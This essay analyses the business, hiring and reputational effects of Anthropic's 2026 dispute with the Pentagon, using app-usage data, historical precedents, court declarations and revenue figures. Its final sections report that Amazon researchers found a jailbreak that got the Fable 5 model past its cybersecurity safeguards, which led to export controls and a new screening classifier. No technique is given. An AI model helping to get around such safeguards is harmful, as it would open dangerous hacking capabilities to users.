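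A new Claude user is worth more on average than a new ChatGPT user. Ray reports in *Claude Surpasses ChatGPT in Per-User Revenue* that, in Sensor Tower's later figures, 13% of Claude's iPhone users paid for a subscription, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's, and Claude earned 1.5 times as much per user. This may not hold for people who downloaded Claude as a protest, since many of them may never have intended to pay.

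### How many daily users the clash could explain

Daily users are the best baseline measure because Similarweb's estimates cover three useful dates. According to TechCrunch's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle*, Claude's app had around 4 million daily users at the start of the year, 5 million at the beginning of February and 11.3 million on March 2.

January's growth was therefore 25%. Another month at that rate would have brought the total to about 6.3 million users (5 million × 1.25). The actual figure was roughly 5 million higher. If growth would otherwise have continued at January's pace or faster, the clash could explain at most those 5 million users. The often-repeated figure of 183% growth since the start of the year is accurate, but at January's pace, almost a third of that increase would have happened without the clash.

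The unexplained part depends little on how one extends the trend. If Claude had added another million users in February instead of 25%, it would be 5.3 million. If growth had stopped, it would be 6.3 million, but nothing suggests that growth was about to stop. Anthropic had already been attracting users faster for months, and it told Semafor that daily sign-ups had tripled since November (*Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat*, 2026).

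By a rough estimate from Sensor Tower's daily figures, about 3.2 million of the 5 million arrived after Amodei's refusal and the other 1.8 million earlier in February. Claude's US daily users grew by 12%, 5% and 8% on the three days from Friday, February 27, and its worldwide daily users grew by 10% on Monday, March 2. If worldwide daily users also grew at the US rate from Friday to Sunday, they rose by about 40% over the four days, from about 8.1 million on Thursday, February 26.

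This estimate combines two firms' data and assumes that growth worldwide matched growth in America. The American response was probably stronger, so the gain over those four days was probably less than 3.2 million. But newspapers had been covering the negotiations for weeks, so the dispute may have brought in some users before the refusal. About 3 million is a reasonable central guess for the immediate effect, with 5 million as the upper limit.

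### The Super Bowl, new features and Claude Code

Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement is the main alternative explanation for February's growth. It mocked OpenAI for introducing ads to ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported a significant increase in sign-ups after the game, according to Fast Company (2026). The game took place between Similarweb's second and third dates, so the 5 million includes everyone who joined because of the advertisement and stayed.

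Monthly data confirm that Claude was growing very quickly before the blacklisting. Visits to its website rose by 43% in February, and only the last two days of the month came after Amodei's refusal. February is three days shorter than January, so visits per day rose by about 58%. Claude's share of daily chatbot app users in the US rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February, according to Apptopia (2026), and to 10% in March.

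Apptopia's head of research, Tom Grant, said of March that the tripling of daily users "looks like a step function, not a trend line" (Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026)). But Claude's share had grown by about the same proportion in February as in March, though the increase was about 2.5 percentage points in February and 6 in March. Two similar proportional increases in a row could be a trend, or two separate jumps, one caused by the advertisement and one by the clash.

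The effect of new features is harder to separate from the effect of the clash because Anthropic released them during it. On February 27, the company made it easier to import a chat history from another chatbot. On March 2, it gave free users a memory feature that only paying customers had before. The import tool probably led more people who were angry at OpenAI over the dispute to switch to Claude, so subtracting its whole effect would understate the clash's effect. But a company without such a tool ready would gain less from a similar dispute.

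Claude's work tools were already attracting customers before the quarrel. TechCrunch names Claude Code, which writes and edits software, and Claude Cowork, which came out in January and does office tasks, as drivers of subscriptions. In late March, Anthropic said that a new feature for controlling a computer had caused another surge. Free users could not use these features, so people had a reason to pay that was unrelated to the Pentagon. The tools may account for much of the long-term growth in subscriptions, but they are a poor explanation for downloads doubling in two days.

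Claude's popularity abroad is another reason not to treat every download as support for the red lines. AI News Hub reports that the app reached first place in 15 other countries, including Canada, the UK, France and Germany. Anthropic's surveillance restriction protected Americans, so it offered people in those countries no direct benefit. They may have admired the refusal anyway, disliked the Trump administration, or heard of Claude for the first time.

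The timing makes it very likely that the clash caused most of the jump from February 27 to March 2. Downloads accelerated the day after the refusal, while Gemini's barely changed, and neither the Super Bowl nor Claude Code explains a sudden increase that weekend. The evidence that the clash caused growth earlier in February or later in March is much weaker.

### Did the new users stay?

Use of Claude stayed above its earlier level, unlike Goya's sales. Ariel (2026), in *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April*, found from Appfigures data that Claude was still among the world's ten most downloaded apps across both app stores that month. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that monthly visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed between 947 million and 969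 million from May to August. Claude's apps had 157 million monthly users in August, about 17 times as many as a year earlier.

Claude's rapid growth ended in the spring, but the audience remained. After the flat summer, visits jumped 23.8% in October to a record 1.25 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (2026). The February dispute is very unlikely to have caused a jump eight months later. Some of the increase came from people using Claude for work. Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026) reports that visits to the page employees reach after logging in through their company rose 14.1% that month, and visits to the developer console rose 37%. However, corporate logins are a tiny part of Claude's total traffic, so they cannot explain most of the increase either.

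The total can also hold steady while people leave. If every protest user had given up Claude by May, newcomers could have replaced them without a visible dip, because the audience was growing by far more than the 3 to 5 million daily users that the clash might explain. Measuring retention therefore requires tracking the people who joined that week.

The available retention figures do not show whether the customers who came because of the clash stayed. Similarweb found that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25%. But the data end in August, so the six-month figure only includes people who joined by around the beginning of March, and most of those who came because of the clash joined too late to be counted. Apptopia's figures for churn, the share of users an app loses, have a similar limitation. Claude's churn fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36%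 in February 2026, before most of the new users had arrived. In March, churn was only 12% among its heaviest users, but people who use an app for over two hours a day are not typical of those who downloaded it in protest.

Anthropic could settle the question from its own records by comparing people who signed up between February 27 and about March 7 with people who signed up in January, and checking what share of each group was still active and paying in September. A director or an influential investor could ask for that comparison. Similar shares would mean that the clash brought in ordinary customers, while a much lower share in the later group would mean that the gain was smaller than the headlines suggested.

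Extending the original baseline to the autumn would not help. Claude's web visits grew by 43% in February, and at that monthly rate they would have reached about 2.5 billion in August, more than two and a half times the actual number. By that comparison, the clash would wrongly appear to have driven away most of Claude's audience. A growth rate from one or two months can be used to estimate the next month, but estimates much further ahead are useless.

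ChatGPT shows even less sign of lasting damage. Its website had about 5.4 billion visits in February, 6.5% fewer than in January, but February is a shorter month and visits per day rose by about 3.5%. Monthly visits were back at the February level in June, then grew for four months in a row to about 6 billion in October, the highest in a year.

ChatGPT lost market share in the spring, but its losses began well before the Pentagon deal. According to Apptopia, March was its fourth straight month of decline. Gemini gained more web traffic share than Claude did. The Decoder reports that Gemini's share rose from 6% to 25.5% over a year, while Claude's rose from 2.2% to 6% in a single month.

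A market share figure also needs a definition of the market. In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT had 38.7% of daily users among seven apps by Apptopia's count and 56.7% of web traffic by Similarweb's. A study that combined websites and apps worldwide put its share at 80.4% in June, its low point, and 81.2% in September. These figures could be used to describe either a collapse or almost complete dominance. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) warns that the apparent leader depends entirely on the measure.

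### Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone

Apple's dispute with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 2016 is the obvious precedent, and people often remember it as a triumph for Apple's brand. In February, a court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, refused in an open letter to customers, arguing that such software would endanger every iPhone. In late March, the FBI dropped its demand because someone else had found a way to unlock the phone.

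Polls differed on whether the public sided with Apple. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 adults within a week of the order and found that 51% wanted Apple to unlock the phone, while 38% did not. Even iPhone owners leaned toward the FBI, 47% to 43%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 46% agreed with Apple's decision and 35% disagreed. The question in that poll included Apple's fear that the government would make similar demands in other cases and that hackers would benefit. As with the polls on Anthropic, the wording changed which side had more support.

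Party loyalty mattered much less in Apple's dispute than in Anthropic's in 2026. In Pew's survey, 56% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats thought Apple should unlock the phone, even though Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott of the company that week. Apple therefore had no large group of sympathizers like the Democrats who sided with Anthropic. Its customers were also divided, whereas the companies that did best in Bhagwat and colleagues' study had customers who agreed with them.

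Apple's scores also barely changed on YouGov's BrandIndex, which regularly surveys consumers about their opinions of companies. Apple was already one of the best-known companies in the world, so few people first heard of it through the news. Supporters also had no easy way to reward it, because most people replace a phone only every few years and those who already owned an iPhone didn't need another.

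Apple's sales show why a baseline matters. In the first three months of 2016, iPhone sales fell for the first time, from 61 million a year earlier to 51 million. In January, three weeks before the court order, Apple had told investors to expect revenue of $50 billion to $53 billion for the quarter, well below the previous year's, so the drop alone is not evidence that the refusal hurt sales. Actual revenue was $50.6 billion. Because the forecast came before the dispute, it is an unusually good baseline, and comparing revenue with it shows no sign of a sizable gain or loss.

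Apple may still have gradually earned more trust from people over how it handles their data. Cook's letter gave it a memorable example, and privacy later became a major theme of its advertising. In 2019, Apple promised on a Las Vegas billboard that "what happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone". Customers who remembered its fight with the FBI might have found that claim more believable.

This is plausible but very hard to show. Apple was already promoting privacy in 2014, and it later added features such as a 2021 prompt that lets people stop apps from tracking them. Any reputation it has for privacy could come from those features, its advertising, or scandals at companies that make money from personal data. The Harris Poll's annual ranking of companies' general reputations doesn't show a steady gain after 2016, since Apple dropped from 5th in 2017 to 29th in 2018. But people can trust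 a company on privacy and think less of it for other reasons, so the ranking doesn't rule out a narrower benefit.

To show a slow gain, researchers would need to have surveyed people with the same question about Apple and privacy before and after February 2016, and with the same question about Google and Samsung. If trust in Apple rose while trust in the others did not, and the rise began before the big advertising campaigns, the refusal would be a good explanation. Pollsters at the time of the dispute instead asked whether Apple should unlock one phone.

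## Measuring the effect on hiring and staff

Engineers and researchers can also reward a company by joining it or staying. At an AI laboratory, their choices may matter more than those of app users. Most people who download Claude add little or nothing to revenue, whereas few people can train a large model or work out why one misbehaves. Most of them could also get a job with a competitor, which would then gain the skills the company lost.

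Pay gives some idea of how scarce qualified staff are. According to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August 2026. It had more than 2,500 employees and over 500 open jobs, more than 60 of them in AI research and engineering.

A better reputation would probably not save Anthropic much on salaries. If it had 2,500 employees earning an average of $400,000 and could pay them 5% less, it would save about $50 million a year, which is little compared with the billions in revenue it told the court it might lose. It would benefit more from hiring people whom money alone would not attract and keeping people who would otherwise leave.

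### Which measures are informative

The best evidence comes from people who choose between similar jobs. A laboratory knows what share of its offers candidates accept, and often which of those candidates also had an offer from a rival. If half of the candidates choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI picked Anthropic in January and two-thirds did in April, at similar pay, the clash would be a likely reason. Pay differences are also evidence, because a candidate who turns down $500,000 elsewhere to earn $400,000 at Anthropic values something about the company at $100,000 a year or more, although that could be the research or the colleagues rather than its reputation.

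Departures and moves between laboratories are easier for outsiders to follow, because people announce new jobs online. But the raw numbers can be misleading, because a laboratory with many employees has more people to lose, and a fast-growing one hires more people from everywhere. Employees may also delay leaving until they own their shares outright.

Applications are weaker evidence because applying takes little effort, and a company that has been in the news for weeks will get many applications from people it would never hire. Open letters are even weaker evidence of recruitment, since an employee who signs one risks annoying a manager but hasn't agreed to work anywhere else.

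### Google's Project Maven

In 2018, Google's staff forced the company to give up military work. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to automatically detect vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, and Google supplied machine learning software for it. Many employees learned about the contract only in early 2018, when colleagues began discussing it and the press reported it.

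In April, employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a petition that said "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 4,000 people signed, about 5% of the workforce. Managers replied that the software only flagged images for a person to review and that the contract was worth just $9 million. Internal emails that later reached the press showed that Google's sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year.

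About a dozen employees had resigned by the middle of May. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later, Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violates international norms, but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity.

A dozen resignations would hardly have affected a company of about 85,000 people. The threat of more resignations and the bad publicity probably did more to change the executives' minds, and Google lost little revenue by giving up such a small contract. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 campaigns against uses of AI and found that victories are often partial or reversible. The victory at Google was partial because the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers,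 and it proved reversible when Google dropped its exclusion of weapons in 2025.

There is no good evidence that the decision improved Google's recruiting. Its parent company, Alphabet, added about 19,000 employees in 2018, more than twice as many as in 2017. But headcount mostly depends on how many jobs a company creates, and about 2,000 of the new employees came from a deal with the phone maker HTC. Even figures on accepted offers would be hard to interpret, because in the same year Google employees protested against a plan for a censored search engine in China, and about 20,000 walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

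Maven also differs from Anthropic's case. Google's staff objected to their own employer's work, and the company backed down without a conflict with the government. The case is good evidence that a laboratory can lose support among its staff by accepting military work, but it doesn't show whether refusing such work increases that support.

### Experiments on employers' political positions

Vanessa Burbano of Columbia Business School tested how workers respond when an employer takes a political position. For *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (Burbano, 2021), she hired freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for short jobs. According to Columbia Business School, about 780 people first did some tasks for one company and answered a survey on social issues. A second company then hired the same people, telling some that it supported or opposed gender-neutral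 bathrooms and telling others nothing about its views. Because the workers had given their opinions to the first company, they had no reason to tailor those opinions to please the second.

Workers who disagreed with the company did the required work less well and volunteered for less extra work. Those who agreed did no better than those who heard nothing.

Burbano's online appendix gives detailed numbers for three earlier experiments, which she left out of the published paper because reviewers advised it. In these experiments, the company told some people its view of the US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and told a comparison group about a change to its name. Burbano then measured how much optional, unpaid work people did.

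| Experiment | Workers | Extra work by those who disagreed | Extra work by those who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry, December 2017 | 863 | 35% less | No significant change |
| Translation, August 2017 to February 2018 | 168 | 80% less | No significant change |
| Data entry, April 2018, message without Trump's name | 980 in the whole experiment | 26% less | No significant change |
| Data entry, April 2018, message naming Trump | As above | No significant change | No significant change |

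In the first data entry job, workers earned $1 for ten entries and could add up to 30 more without pay. The comparison group added 10.5 on average, people who agreed with the company added 9.9, and people who disagreed added 6.8.

The 80% figure is the least reliable. Only 14 of the translators said they disagreed with the company, and Burbano thinks others hid their disagreement from an employer they hoped to work for again. The 26% figure is only weakly significant. Disagreement had no clear effect when the message named Trump, which is odd because Anthropic's support among Republicans was far lower in the poll that named Hegseth. Burbano suggests that Trump's climate policy may no longer have been news by April 2018.

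If AI researchers behave like these freelancers, a public stand will not make staff who agree with it work harder, and it may discourage those who disagree. That would be a bigger problem at a large company like Google, where views on military work probably vary more, than at a small laboratory that people join partly for its values. But the freelancers were doing brief jobs for strangers, and engineers may care much more about limits on a product they build themselves.

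Wanting a job is also different from working hard at it, and another of Burbano's studies comes closer to measuring the former. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) told some candidates for short online jobs about the employer's social responsibility and then recorded what pay they would accept. In the first of two experiments, the information marginally reduced the pay they asked for. A good reputation might therefore help a company hire people without making them more productive.

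### The letters of February and March 2026

On February 26, the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI by that afternoon. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 soon afterward, about half of whom gave their names. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand.

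Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI perhaps 10,000, so the open letter's 900 signatures represent about 0.4% of the two workforces, while 5% of Google's staff signed the Maven petition. But most of Alphabet's employees do not build AI models, and those who do are the ones Anthropic might want to hire. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that more than 100 of Google's AI employees separately asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits on Gemini. OpenAI's employees were also at least five times as likely as Alphabet's to sign the open letter on its first day.

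The clash could help Anthropic hire people from rival laboratories only if they agreed with its position. The letters are good evidence that some did, but poor evidence that anyone planned to move. The signers were asking their own employers to adopt Anthropic's limits, and if the employers had done so, the signers would have had less reason to leave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company shared the red lines. The Axios article *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI wanted to enforce them partly by keeping its models in the cloud and having researchers with security clearances track their use. Employees who believed this could stay at OpenAI with a clear conscience, even after it signed its Pentagon contract.

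At least one OpenAI executive resigned over the contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorization. Giving up a senior job is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so her resignation is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature. OpenAI lost an executive, but Anthropic gains from a departure like hers only if the person joins it or persuades others to.

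### Staff were already moving to Anthropic

Anthropic was attracting safety-minded staff long before the clash. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over safety concerns and joined Anthropic the same month, The Verge reported. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a large grantmaker to help design Claude's character, a move he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). In January 2026, Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field) reports that she had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress.

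The venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in May 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Many of the people who left OpenAI for Anthropic after February 2026 would therefore probably have moved anyway, so a list of them is weak evidence that the conflict affected hiring.

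A two-year retention rate is also too slow for judging the clash, because it will not be available until 2028 for people who joined in March 2026. Someone with access to career data could get a result sooner by counting how many people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic each month from September 2025 to August 2026, as a share of OpenAI's staff, and doing the same for companies that had no part in the dispute. If the clash helped, moves from OpenAI should have increased more than moves from the other companies after February. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is only a reasonable guess that Anthropic's recruiting improved.

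Even that comparison would have to account for financial incentives. By August, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, which could make many of its employees rich. An engineer who joined that summer may have admired the red lines, wanted the shares, or both. The shares also discourage existing staff from leaving, so a low departure rate after February would be weak evidence of loyalty to the company's principles.

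Anthropic's leaders seem to have the same worry. Amodei has reportedly said the company's financial incentives could make it harder to keep people committed to its mission. Fore reports that interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. Others can rehearse a better answer, and some candidates already spend more than $4,000 on private interview coaching.

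### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he was quitting and leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

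Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had spent three years at the two companies but only four months at Anthropic, so he must have arrived around May, after the clash. In a count of moves between laboratories, he would have appeared as a gain for Anthropic in the spring and a loss in the autumn. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss the resignation as a publicity stunt.

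Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped attract him. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not think it was cutting corners on safety. But he said this after working there, so it does not establish why he joined. He objected that competition would eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead.

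Some colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that such people stay because they believe a less careful competitor will get ahead if they stop.

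Counting departures would miss most of the damage that a resignation like Coxon's can do. One resignation among more than 2,500 employees is not a trend, and Anthropic had lost staff over similar concerns before. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left in early February, before the clash came to a head, with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. More senior people had given warnings like Coxon's at least four times since 2023, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but his spread much further. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

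A reputation for safety makes such resignations more likely. When safety work falls short, employees who joined to make AI safer lose their main reason for being there, but those who joined for the money have little reason to leave. The company's public promises also give employees a standard to judge it by and an argument to use if they speak out. Shares do less to keep these employees. An interview question about worthless stock is meant to find candidates who care about something else, and Coxon behaved much as an interviewer would expect from someone who answered it well.

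A resignation probably also gets more press attention when the employer is known for caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called Coxon's departure "all the more striking" because Anthropic has made responsible AI a core part of its identity.

Coxon urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions at work. He was directly challenging the people whom Anthropic's reputation attracts. If many of them left as he did, Anthropic could lose a larger share of its staff than a rival whose employees came mainly for the pay or the research.

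A director who wants to know whether the conflict helped the company keep staff should ask why people leave as well as how many do. Losing ten engineers to better-paid jobs is normal in a competitive market. If three safety researchers leave and give up their shares because they no longer believe the company's promises, the company may already be losing the reputation that attracted them.

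## Counting what a clash costs

Companies rarely publish what a political dispute costs them, but Anthropic did so within two weeks. US courts usually suspend a government measure early only if the company suing shows that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, so three Anthropic executives signed declarations for the March 9 lawsuits. They knew the business better than any outsider, but they also had a reason to make the damage look large, and most of it had not yet happened.

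### What the executives told the court

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in a declaration that the loss would depend on how nervous customers became. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of the declaration. If customers concluded only that they could not use Claude for Pentagon work, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If many feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their own government contracts, the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars".

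Rao was also worried about investors. Anthropic had earned just over $5 billion in total and had raised more than $60 billion in outside capital, so it could not pay for its next models out of sales. He described a loop in which investors avoid a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid a company that is struggling to raise money. One large investor had already told him that the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

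The other two declarations came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran public sector sales, and Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer. The table draws mainly on The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

| Item | Amount | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A partner switched to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration | A contract worth several million dollars a year, plus over $100 million of expected revenue | Lost |
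| A financial technology customer halved its contract | $5 million | Lost |
| A customer paused a contract | $15 million | Delayed |
| Customers held up deals over cancellation rights | $80 million | Delayed |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | Expected loss |
| All expected public sector business | Over $500 million a year | Feared loss |
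| Anthropic's total 2026 revenue | Hundreds of millions to multiple billions | Feared loss |

Only the first two rows describe customers who had taken business away. The $100 million in those rows was revenue that Anthropic hoped to earn, so the confirmed loss was perhaps $10 million a year. A deal that stalled in March could have closed by the summer. Adding up the column also counts the same dollars several times, because the Pentagon contracts are part of the public sector total, which is part of Rao's estimate.

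### What happened afterward

The Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies began withdrawing Claude within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin's injunction on March 26 limited the damage.

In mid-June, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). This loss could outlast the lawsuits, whoever wins them, because a department that has gone to the trouble of setting up several suppliers has little reason to depend on one of them again.

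It is harder to tell what commercial customers did. More than 100 contacted Anthropic to ask about the designation, but that doesn't mean they left. Trade associations told Lin that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, though the passage she quoted includes no amounts. Figma, which uses Claude in its design software, warned its investors about the dispute. The warning didn't directly cost Anthropic money, but it shows that choosing Claude had become something a customer might have to explain to its shareholders.

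Rao's fear about investors did not come true. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic's valuation rose from the $380 billion announced in February to $965 billion in its May funding round. The valuation might have been even higher without the clash, but the company could still raise money.

Legal fees are probably one of the smaller costs. Anthropic has paid for two lawsuits and a request for a rehearing, which might total tens of millions of dollars at large law firms' rates.

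### The prospectus of October 2026

In early October, Reuters saw Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file about its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). That is well below Scott Alexander's estimate of 5% for defense work, though his figure may have included sales to contractors. It also contradicts Bove's statement that the company "still relies heavily on federal contracts". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion.

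Even so, Anthropic treats the conflict as a serious risk. The public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers could delay or forgo purchases.

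Such warnings are weak evidence of actual harm. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers include nearly everything. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn about policy changes, and that SpaceX also told investors that worse relations with US agencies could harm it. But SpaceX described its government relationships as critical to its business, while Anthropic is concerned that a customer that provides less than 1% of its revenue could frighten its other customers.

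### Why revenue growth does not prove a payoff

Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the three months after the government blacklisted the company, from about $14 billion in February to about $47 billion in May. Annualized revenue projects revenue from a recent period, often a month, over a full year, so it measures the current pace of sales, not what the company earned in a year. The timing alone doesn't show that the company's stand caused the growth.

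Anthropic's earlier growth trend accounts for part of the increase. The company said in February that its annualized revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At exactly tenfold a year, revenue grows by 78% in three months, which would have taken it from $14 billion to about $25 billion. The trend does not explain the remaining $22 billion.

Consumers can account for very little of that. The clash brought in at most 5 million extra daily users by early March. If all of them had paid $20 a month, they would have added $1.2 billion a year, about 5% of the unexplained amount. If 13% had paid, the share of paying users that Sensor Tower found among Claude's iPhone users, they would have added $156 million, less than 1%.

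Most of the growth must therefore have come from businesses and developers, the customers the blacklisting was supposed to scare away. Claude Code and Anthropic's other work tools were already selling well before the clash. Some managers may also have trusted the company more after its refusal, but nobody has shown that many did.

Fast growth can also hide a loss. If the clash cost Anthropic $1 billion in annual sales, its annualized revenue in May would have been $48 billion without it, rather than $47 billion, and no outsider could have noticed the difference.

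### The June 2026 export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model that it considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to show the government powerful models before releasing them.

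Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the Trump administration, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials gave no details and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

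According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a license before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

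The order was legally new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce had imposed it through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

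The shutdown ended in two stages. On June 26, Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. On June 30, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did and promised in return:

- It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.
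- It will give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and share its fixes.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.

According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, so part of the agreement formalized existing practice. The worse experience for programmers and the extra work before each release were new burdens.

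### Was it about safety or the earlier quarrel?

The government said it acted because the models were dangerous. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities, and one blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to it. Kessler denied that a phone call had decided the matter and said Commerce had relied on "our evaluation of the risks". Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted several parts of the legal reasoning, but thought that what was publicly known about the models gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

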